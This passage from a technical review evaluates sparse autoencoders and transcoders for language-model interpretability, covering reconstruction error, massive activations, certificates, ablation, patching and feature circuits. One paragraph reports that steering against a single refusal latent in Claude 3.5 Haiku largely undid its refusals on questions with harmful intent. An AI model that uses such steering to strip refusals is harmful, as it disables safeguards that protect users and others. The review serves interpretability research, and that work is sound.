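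However, an SAE's error can easily do more damage than a random error of the same size. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, a random direction typically has only about 1/√768, or 4%, of its length along any given direction. A random error is therefore spread over many directions that later layers may hardly use, while an SAE's error is more likely to lie along directions in which real activations vary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) cites two follow-up studies that instead used errors pointing along the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and with this baseline the gap disappeared. SAE errors are thus no worse than other errors that resemble real activations, but squared distance is still a poor guide to damage.

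Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation to the error for open SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. As O'Neill and colleagues did with their medical SAEs, they used the map to find the part of the error that missing directions could account for. The best map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and less for wider dictionaries and higher L0. A linear function of the activation predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation across tokens in most layers, though less in the first and last few. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

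For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, they fitted the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary of W latents as

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

By this formula, going from 16,000 latents to a million lowers the unexplained share from 0.31 to 0.22, and no width can bring it below 0.186. Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction lowers the share to about 0.122 at every width tested, so wider dictionaries seem to reduce only the linearly predictable part. The 0.186 floor is an extrapolation, like Gao and colleagues' floor for GPT-4, but part of this one is linearly predictable, and better training might reduce that part.

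SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable latents, which suggests that it contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would eventually learn. The nonlinear part still raises the model's loss in proportion to its own size.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. They first replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that builds up the code step by step. This improved the reconstructions but reduced the nonlinear error very little, so the encoder's mistakes in choosing latents probably account for only a small part of it. They also predicted the error with a linear map from the outputs of SAEs earlier in the model, which reduced it more. The earlier outputs evidently contain some of the information that a later SAE misses. Using them makes the reconstruction more accurate, but it also makes the code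 at a single layer less self-contained.

### Massive activations

Another weakness of explained variance is that one direction can dominate it. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few positions, often the first token. These massive activations are associated with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention from many attention heads. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect at the middle layer of ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1).

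Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The unexplained share, U, then splits into two parts:

U_total = w × U_PC1 + (1 − w) × U_rest

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so U_total is close to (1 − w) × U_rest. For Qwen2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and the SAE leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. U_total is then 0.00112 × 0.33, or 0.00037, which gives the SAE an explained variance of 0.9996. The unused number s in the toy model inflated the score in the same way, but the model does use massive activations, so an SAE can't simply drop them.

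The table shows results for five of the models, with TopK SAEs at k = 64. The last column is for SAEs trained with a correction called PC1 bypass.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 | Loss increase (nats) | Loss increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
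| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 |

Gemma-2-2B's SAE leaves ten times as much of the total variance unexplained as GPT-2's, yet the two raise the loss by similar amounts. Their unexplained shares of the variance outside PC1 are closer together, though these don't predict the increase in loss precisely either.

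Massive activations also distort what an SAE learns. Suppose an activation is 1,000 along PC1 and zero in a perpendicular direction. One latent pointing along PC1 can rebuild it with a value of 1,000. So can two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a value of 1,000, because their perpendicular parts cancel. Infinitely many such pairs work, and TopK training doesn't favor any of them as long as they fit within k. Each training run therefore learns a different set of latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

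Tiles also look very important in ablation tests. Ablating one of the pair leaves a component of 870 uncancelled in the perpendicular direction, which can do far more damage than ablating an ordinary latent. Researchers often rank latents by this damage, and tiles fill the top of such rankings. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

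An L1 penalty discourages tiles because it penalizes the sum of the latents' values, which is 2,000 for the pair above and 1,000 for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred across runs rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. SAEs with the old ReLU and L1 design had shares of 95% to 100% in all eight models where they compared designs. Researchers abandoned the L1 penalty because of shrinkage, but it evidently had this benefit, which few had noticed.

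PC1 bypass subtracts the PC1 component before encoding, trains the SAE on what remains and adds the component back to the reconstruction. This frees capacity, because on tokens with massive activations the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. Bypass reduced the increase in the model's loss by 44% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1% to 11% in the eight other models tested. A small part of the gain comes from passing along one extra number, the size of the PC1 component. Bypass also leaves PC1 outside the dictionary, so the latents no longer describe a part of the activation that the model relies on. For an existing SAE, leaving latents partly aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking made the top 50 about as reproducible as bypass did.

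The distortion varies a lot between models, layers and training methods. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 has only 11% of the variance and the problem disappears. In the two Gemma 2 models, the most important latents were reproducible without correction. Among released dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the unexplained share overall for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times for Qwen-Scope. But Qwen-Scope's developers excluded extreme activations during training, and when Delisle and Tan did roughly the same in their evaluation, Qwen-Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03.

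They did not test the dictionaries of He and colleagues, but a dominant direction could explain why raising L0 in those dictionaries improved the loss but barely changed explained variance. A dominant direction may also affect loss recovered. Zeroing the residual stream removes the massive activations along with everything else. If their absence causes much of the damage, a reconstruction could get a high score largely by restoring PC1.

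### Training on the output itself

Squared error is an imperfect guide to behaviour. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on behaviour directly, calling them end-to-end SAEs. During training, the language model stays frozen and runs on the SAE's reconstructions. The loss is the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstructions, plus a sparsity penalty. Gradients pass back through the model's later layers to the SAE. On GPT-2 Small, these SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary ones while using fewer active latents, and their latents seemed just as interpretable.

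The toy model shows the appeal of end-to-end training. An autoencoder trained on squared error uses a latent for s first, whereas one trained end-to-end would leave out s and encode whether the subject is plural.

The toy model also shows the main objection. Its later layers need only one of the two plural signals, u and v, so an end-to-end decoder could write u = 1 and v = 0 for every plural subject. The verbs would all be right and the KL divergence would be zero, but v would be wrong each time. Real models have many more layers in which a wrong activation can still lead to the right output, and end-to-end training rewards any code that takes advantage of this. A low KL divergence is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness when the SAE was trained on it than when it wasn't.

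Braun and colleagues found that end-to-end SAEs could preserve the output while producing different activations in later layers. They therefore trained another version whose loss also includes the squared error at those layers. This version kept most of the improvement and stayed closer to the original activations. In the toy model, the additional term would penalize the wrong v, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and the error would persist in later layers. It wouldn't penalize a code that gives the right activations on ordinary text but combines signals the model keeps separate.

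Running and differentiating through the rest of the model at every training step takes a lot of compute. Adam Karvonen showed in 2025 that doing this only in a short fine-tuning stage works nearly as well. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which reduced the added loss from substituting the reconstruction by 20% to 50%.

Matthew Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement, 30% to 55%, by using LoRA to fine-tune the language model around the SAE. The SAE itself didn't change, so the rest of the model clearly did compensate. Karvonen also found that combining several such repairs gave little more than one of them alone. The methods probably correct the same fairly simple error, so the gain from KL fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the latents match the model's features better.

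### A certificate for the original model

Substitution tests measure damage on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use such measurements to derive an upper bound on the original model's expected loss over all text of the same kind. They call this bound a certificate, and argue that an SAE is faithful in a limited, predictive sense if the bound is still informative when derived using the reconstruction.

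Let R(M) be the expected loss of the original model M, and R(S) its expected loss when it runs on the reconstructions. On any text, the original loss is at most the loss with the reconstructions plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over texts gives

R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε

where ε is the average absolute difference, or loss gap.

The next step restricts the SAE to a pool of latents. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on separate calibration text and collect every latent that is among the 64 strongest for some token. Let R(G) be the expected loss when the SAE may use only this pool. The restriction makes no difference unless a new text calls for a latent outside the pool, which happens with probability η, the support mismatch. To limit the harm in such cases, they mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. No token can then have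 a probability near zero, and two losses can differ by at most Δ, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The result is

R(M) ≤ R(G) + ε + Δη

or proxy risk plus loss gap plus support mismatch. All three are expectations that one can only estimate from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N bounded measurements is likely to be from its expectation, and it adds a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 samples, the bound is 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 plus a margin of 0.75, or about 7.92 bits, with 95% confidence.

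They also compute a more conservative certificate whose margin covers every possible pool of the same size. They call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. These are the results at the smallest sample they tried for which the conservative certificate met this standard, with losses in bits:

| Model | Samples | Measured loss of the original | Direct bound without the SAE | Certificate | Conservative certificate | Uniform guess |
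|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The certificate bounds the original model's loss, and measuring that model directly gives a tighter bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say they care only whether a bound that goes through the SAE remains informative. But doing better than a uniform guess is an extremely low standard for a language model.

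A little arithmetic shows how low. Reconstructions nearly always raise the loss, so R(S) is about R(M) + ε and the bound is about R(M) + 2ε, with the loss gap counted twice. For Llama-3-8B, 5.3 + 2ε stays below 16.97 as long as ε is less than about 5.8 bits per token. With enough data, an SAE could therefore do enormous damage and still get a non-vacuous certificate. The results for individual layers bear this out:

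| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss gap (bits) | Same top token as the original | Certificate with unlimited samples | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 | 27.3% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 | 54.1% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 | 58.2% |

The intact model scores 63.4% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning with four options. Layer 20 gets a non-vacuous certificate even though the reconstruction changes the top token at almost two thirds of positions. Layer 16 misses a non-vacuous certificate by 0.08 bits, and only because its pool lacked some of the latents that new text required. With a complete pool, its bound would be a non-vacuous 16.17 bits, but the top token would still match at less than a fifth of positions.

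These results are poor partly because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 latents per token in Llama SAEs trained to use 192. At layer 16 the reconstructions raised the loss by 5.4 bits, or 3.8 nats. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE to use 64 latents at the same layer of the very similar Llama-3.1-8B, and it raised the loss by only 0.09 nats. The texts and the exact measures differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of about 40. The steep improvement towards later layers may therefore be due more to truncating these SAEs than to Llama itself. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 128 latents at layer 30, the conservative certificate became non-vacuous at about 1,000 samples.

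The bound also holds only for the kind of text it was measured on. It stayed non-vacuous when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but became vacuous when every token was random. They also gave each latent's value to a different, randomly chosen latent, using the same reassignment throughout. The loss gap rose substantially in all three models, so the reconstructions depend on which direction goes with which value. They point out that a dictionary with no interpretable latents could be just as sensitive to this reassignment.

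A certificate with a much stricter threshold would still concern only the model's loss on unmodified text. The toy code that keeps s but merges the two plural signals has a loss gap of zero, so it would receive the best possible certificate even though it gets the mechanism wrong.

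## Intervening on single latents and on circuits of latents

A substitution test gives one score for a whole dictionary. To find out what a single latent does, researchers have to change only that latent. The text that activates it isn't enough to tell them this, because SAE training optimizes latents to reconstruct variation in the activation whether or not later layers use that variation. The number s in the toy model was an invented example, and Shi and colleagues describe a real one from Braun and colleagues' end-to-end study. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with its value from other text, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. An end-to-end SAE whose loss also covered later activations had only two latents around that direction.

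Ablation, patching and steering give different evidence about whether the model uses a latent. Ablating a latent shows whether the output depends on it on a given text. Patching it shows whether the difference between two texts passes through it. Steering shows only that later layers respond to the latent's direction, perhaps at a strength the latent never reaches without intervention.

Intervening on a single latent can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues cite a preliminary Anthropic report from November 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy. Adding harmful intent to the questions lowered its accuracy to 48.1%, and steering against a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. The report includes no broad test of what else the steering changed.

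An intervention can also fail simply because the latent was inactive. In a synthetic test by Bal (2026), also cited by Shi and colleagues, 22 latents had directions that closely matched known features. Two of them were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the number rose to as many as 17.

### Keeping the reconstruction error in place

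The reconstruction is never exact, so putting an edited reconstruction into the model would change two things at once. Researchers avoid this by writing the activation as

h = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, b is the decoder's constant and ε is the reconstruction error. They compute ε once, on the unedited activation, and add it back after the edit. Changing latent i from zᵢ to zᵢ′ then gives

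h′ = h + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

so the activation moves along one direction only.

Suppose the activation is (5, 3) and the SAE returns (4.5, 2.6), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.4). One latent has the direction (0, 1) and a value of 2. If we ablate this latent and keep the error, the activation becomes (5, 1). If we also drop the error, it becomes (4.5, 0.6), and any change in the output could come from ablating the latent or from dropping the error.

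However, the reconstruction error left in place may contain part of the concept under study, such as the part missing from the reconstruction because of shrinkage. If so, the test understates the latent's effect.

### From indirect effects to a small circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended this idea from one latent to the whole model in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They applied SAEs to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and treated each latent and each error at a given token position as a node in the model's computation. They then looked for the nodes that matter for subject-verb agreement.

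Their measure of importance is the indirect effect. Take the clean text "The teacher" and the patch text "The teachers", and let the metric m be log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect of node a is

IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The expression do(a = a_patch) means that the model runs on the clean text with node a fixed at its value from the patch text. A large positive effect means that changing this node alone moves the model's prediction towards "are". When there is no natural patch text, the node is set to zero instead.

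Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every node, and each Pythia SAE alone has 32,768 latents. Marks and colleagues therefore start from a linear approximation called attribution patching:

IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇ₐm measures how fast the metric changes as the node changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all nodes at once.

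The approximation fails when the metric doesn't respond in a straight line. Suppose a later layer ignores a latent until its value exceeds 1, so that m = max(0, a − 1), and the latent is 0 on the clean text and 3 on the patch text. The true effect is 2. But the gradient at zero is zero, so the estimate is zero as well. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at N points between the two values:

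IE(a) ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm(αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

where α runs over 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N. With N = 10, the gradient in the example is 1 at seven points and 0 at three, which gives 0.7 × 3, or 2.1. Marks and colleagues found that the simpler method was accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it gave values that were too low. They used integrated gradients with ten points, although this costs more because nodes that depend on one another need separate runs.

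They average each node's estimated effect over many pairs of sentences and keep the nodes whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. They use a similar approximation to estimate how much each connection between two nodes contributes, and remove the weak connections using a second threshold. The remaining nodes and connections form the circuit, C.

To test it, they run the model with every node outside C set to its average value and record the average metric, m(C). If M is the full model, ∅ is the empty circuit and M∖C is everything except the circuit, the two ratios that Arora and colleagues also use are

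faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The scores leave out the first third of the circuit, because early components respond to particular words and the test sentences use different ones.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that account for most of the behaviour | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons that account for half of it | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
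| Nodes in the circuit that the researchers interpreted | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The completeness results were similar. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes was enough to remove the models' ability to choose the right verb, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

Two choices about what counts as a node weaken the comparison with neurons. First, Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates that no nonlinear function acts on. Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons show how much this choice matters. Second, the node counts include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector but counts as one node. In the first version of their paper (2024), Marks and colleagues reported that the errors of the Pythia SAEs accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance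 in the activations. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance fell severely, and even large circuits could not restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

Shi and colleagues point out that researchers have interpreted only the small circuits, which have a faithfulness of 0.21. Marks and colleagues kept these circuits small enough to label every node by hand. The circuits cover sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where a clause separates the subject from its verb. The figures of 100 and 500 nodes are averages over four sentence types, so they are consistent with the low score for this type. In both models, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote the matching verb form. Others detect where the clause ends and carry the subject's number to that point. Gemma also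 has latents that track the number of the current noun phrase until it ends.

This is a plausible algorithm, but running it alone reproduces only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb. The rest depends on nodes below the threshold, which nobody has labelled. They may implement many weaker copies of the same algorithm, or do something else.

Marks and colleagues also automated the procedure for thousands of behaviours in Pythia-70M, which they found by clustering text. The circuit for one cluster, where the next word is "to", separated two mechanisms. One responds to words like "asked", which often precede an infinitive, and the other responds to the object of a verb or preposition, as in "allow the user to". Such distinctions are hard to see from the text alone. However, nobody has measured how many of the automatically generated circuits are correct.

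### Removing latents that a classifier should not use

A circuit is also useful if it shows what to remove. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method they call SHIFT, for a classifier that relies on the wrong information. They trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. SHIFT has four steps:

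1. Find the circuit of latents behind the classifier's answers on the training data.
2. Read examples of the text that activates each latent, and judge whether the latent is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still at zero.

A person judged 55 of the circuit's 67 latents irrelevant in Pythia, and 43 of 46 in Gemma. The researchers then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on whichever of these four groups it did worst on, and its accuracy at predicting gender, which should be close to 50%.

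| Method | Pythia: worst group | Pythia: gender | Gemma: worst group | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 87.4% | 18.2% | 81.9% |
| Random latents removed | 24.4% | 87.5% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 52.0% | 92.9% | 52.4% |
| Latents chosen with balanced data | 62.9% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 53.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 41.5% | 73.2% | 5.6% | 84.3% |
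| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 60.1% | 86.7% | 50.1% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 49.4% | 93.1% | 50.6% |

Retraining on the biased data didn't bring the bias back, so the removed latents must have carried most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use. The random control rules out the possibility that removing any 55 latents would help.

This is good evidence of a causal effect and one of the more convincing practical uses of SAEs, because it needs no examples of male nurses or female professors. But the person judging the latents knew that gender was irrelevant, which is also a form of supervision. On Gemma, the concept bottleneck, which classifies biographies by how close their activations are to a few hand-chosen keywords, did much better than the version of SHIFT without retraining. Shi and colleagues add that the Gemma classifier used the layer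 that generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement. They also say that nobody compared SHIFT with simply removing a direction fitted to gender.

Karvonen and colleagues based SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal on SHIFT. They prefer ablation to steering for this test because steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when many other latents also represent the concept. Ablation, which sets latents to zero, removes a concept only if it covers nearly all the latents that represent it.

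### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

Removing gender was a success partly because it left profession intact. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes this selectivity its main test. The aim is to change one attribute of an entity inside the model without changing the others. The dataset has five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. A city's attributes include its country, language and continent.

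To test a set of latents for "continent", they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but give those latents the values they have on a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. They then do the same with "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain French. Huang and colleagues call the share of successful changes Cause and the share of other attributes left intact Iso, and combine them as

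Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

Researchers take the values for an intervention from a real sentence because most values they could choose would never occur in the model, and they would learn little about how it normally works from its response to those.

On Llama2-7B, the SAE scored 48.6% on new cities and other entities, and 46.8% on new sentence templates. The best method scored 60.1% and 65.6%. It learns a subspace by training directly on the outcome of such swaps, with one part of its loss for the attribute that should change and another for those that shouldn't. Each score is the average of Cause and Iso, so an intervention that did nothing would score 50% on prompts that the model answers correctly, since Cause would be 0 and Iso would be 1.

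The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues chose its latents by how well they predicted an attribute, which doesn't guarantee that they affect the output. They then put the edited reconstruction into the model without adding back the reconstruction error, so part of the damage came from the SAE's inaccuracy. They acknowledge that this makes an SAE with a large error unfaithful to the model.

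Some failures to separate attributes may reflect how the model stores them. A city's country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent were easier. If a model stores two attributes together, a faithful dictionary should not separate them, so a perfect score would be the wrong goal.

SAEBench's version trains a mask to select which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, so the selection depends on the effect of copying them. Scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well beyond the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that allowing fewer active latents forces the SAE to combine several concepts in each latent.

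### Predicting a latent's effect from the weights

All these tests begin by running the model on text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead predict a latent's role from the weights, and use ablation only to check the prediction. They multiply the latent's encoder and decoder vectors by the parts of the model that connect to them, which gives four results:

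- Encoder vector times the token embeddings: which input tokens should activate the latent.
- Decoder direction times the output matrix: which next tokens it should promote.
- Decoder direction times the next layer's query matrices: how it should change what a token attends to.
- Decoder direction times the next layer's key matrices: how it should change how much attention a token receives.

Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its top-ranked tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and stand out clearly from the rest. In the Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents are semantic when judged by their output tokens, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate matrices for input and output tokens, early latents mostly match input tokens and late ones mostly match output tokens. The exact shares depend on thresholds that the researchers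 set by inspection, but the pattern across layers holds for other thresholds.

To check the predictions, they ablated 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activates it most. They paired each one with a non-semantic latent from the same layer that was active on the same token and had a direction of similar length, and ablated that too. Ablating the semantic latent changed the logit of its predicted token more in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change per layer ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

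Attention was tested in the same way. Ablating latents expected to direct a token's attention to a few targets changed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating the comparison latents. Ablating latents expected to attract attention changed it 9 to 37 times as much. Some of these latents have no coherent list of tokens, so descriptions based on text could easily miss what they do.

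The effects are strong and the control is sensible, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Subtracting a direction that points towards a token's output vector will lower that token's logit unless later layers counteract it. The researchers also used the texts on which each latent was most active, and measured the size of the change, ignoring its sign. Their results support the predicted direct effects, but they did not test the longer routes through several layers.

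A latent's connections to later parts of the model may help with those. Shi and colleagues cite a May 2026 Anthropic experiment on latents from a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates MLP layers. A language model was given three to five latents that looked alike and had to pick out the one that would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the right latent's average rank was 0.457 when the language model was given only the text that activated each candidate. Adding the tokens each candidate promotes and the later latents it affects improved the average to 0.355, which is still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

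### Values that the model never produces

Steering often multiplies a latent far beyond its usual value, and the model's response may then reflect little of its normal computation. In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues review, Cassano and colleagues measured this in image generators by multiplying latents by a negative number to erase a concept. At a typical strength, between 45% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, and 43% to 61% of the images had visible faults, compared with 1% or 2% without editing. The latents had found the right parts of the image, and when the researchers used one SAE's latents only to locate the concept and replaced those parts by other means, the share of faulty images fell from 57% to 16.3%.

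RAVEL partly controls for this problem by using values from real text. Ablating a latent is also a milder change than ablating a neuron or a whole activation, because most latents are already at zero on most tokens. Neither fully solves the problem, since an activation that combines Tokyo's continent with Paris's language may never occur, even if each value is normal by itself. Testing several intervention strengths, and comparing each with a change of equal length in another direction, helps show whether an effect is specific to the latent.

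### Components that compensate

An ablation can have no effect even when the model uses the latent. In the toy model with two plural signals, ablating u or v alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to produce a plural verb. Both indirect effects are zero, so a threshold would drop both nodes from the circuit. Patching in the opposite direction reveals them, since setting u to 1 when the subject is singular makes the verb plural.

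Real models have such backups. In the name task, Kevin Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that start copying the right name when the usual name mover heads are ablated. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw similar compensation after ablating whole attention layers in a larger model, and called it the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later found that this self-repair is usually incomplete and varies between prompts, and that part of it comes from layer normalisation rescaling what remains.

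Researchers can detect compensation by comparing the full effect of ablating a component with its direct contribution to the logits, measured with the later layers held fixed. They can also ablate suspected backups together, or use the completeness score, which can reveal a backup that the circuit leaves out. Because compensation can hide a latent's role, a small effect from ablating one latent is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. This objection doesn't apply to a large effect.

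### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described another way a large effect can mislead, which they called an illusion of subspace patching. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The value of a is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but no later layer uses it. Later layers produce a plural verb if b is positive, but on ordinary text b is always 0 and the verb depends on something elsewhere in the model.

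Suppose the direction (1, 1)/√2 is patched from a plural sentence into a singular one. The singular activation is (−1, 0) and the plural one is (1, 0). Their components along this direction differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the singular activation and gives (0, 1). Since b is now positive, the model produces a plural verb. The patch transfers the right information and changes the output as predicted, but the model never produces the verb this way without the patch. The patch works because its direction combines the first coordinate, which differs between the sentences but has no effect on the verb, with b, which can affect the verb but never varies without the patch.

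Two checks expose the problem. The first is to patch the whole activation, which here gives (1, 0), leaves b at 0 and has no effect. A direction that seems to have more effect than the whole activation is suspect. The second is to split the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and patch along each separately. Here neither patch has any effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used this kind of split on an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small and found that the effect of a learned direction depended on the part that doesn't change the layer's output on its own.

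Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. A real feature's direction can include a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part doesn't by itself discredit the direction. The comparison with the whole activation is harder to dismiss, although compensation elsewhere in the activation could also make a part appear to have a stronger effect than the whole.

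The risk is greatest for methods that search for a direction by its effect on the output, like the best-scoring method on RAVEL. An ordinary SAE learns its directions from the activations alone, and since b never varies, including b in a direction would not improve reconstruction. But learned directions are slightly wrong, and steering magnifies the error. A latent with the direction (1, 0.02) changes b by 0.02 at its normal value of 1, but by 1 at a strength of 50, which is enough to produce the same false success as the patch. Choosing the best of thousands of latents by their steering effect makes such false successes more likely, so ablating the chosen latent at its normal value on ordinary text should also have an effect.

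## Transcoders: imitating a layer's computation

Ablation and patching can show that a latent affects the output, but not how the model computed the latent's value. Researchers have to trace that computation through the MLPs, and SAEs are poorly suited to this. An SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output describe the two vectors but not the step between them. A latent's direction usually combines many neurons, so the link between an input latent and an output latent runs through thousands of them. Each neuron is nonlinear, so the strength of that link depends on the rest of the text.

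In an example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), patching on one sentence might show that an input latent for Polish surnames activates a certain output latent. But English surnames might activate that output latent too, and in other sentences the Polish latent might not activate it. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general picture but hides what happened in each one.

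### Predicting an MLP's output from its input

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE and a different target. Instead of reproducing its input x, it learns to predict what the MLP outputs for x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The result is a wider MLP with few active units that imitates the original one. Each latent has an encoder row e, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction d, which writes to it. The contribution of latent i to the pre-activation of latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is

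zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, while zᵢ varies with the text. If the dot product is 0.5 and latent i has a value of 3, latent i adds 1.5 to latent j's pre-activation. Liu and Deng used the same calculation, with token embeddings in place of dᵢ, to predict which tokens activate a latent. For one latent in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all from European surnames, mostly Polish.

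However, a large dot product does not prove that a connection matters. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that when millions of latents share the residual stream, many pairs overlap even though they are never active together. The paper therefore multiplies the dot product by E[zᵢzⱼ]/E[zⱼ], which is large only for pairs that are often active on the same text. This made the strongest connections of a latent for saying the name of a game much easier to interpret. But the rankings then depend heavily on co-activation statistics, and the method handles inhibition badly, because a latent that reliably suppresses another is seldom active when the other is.

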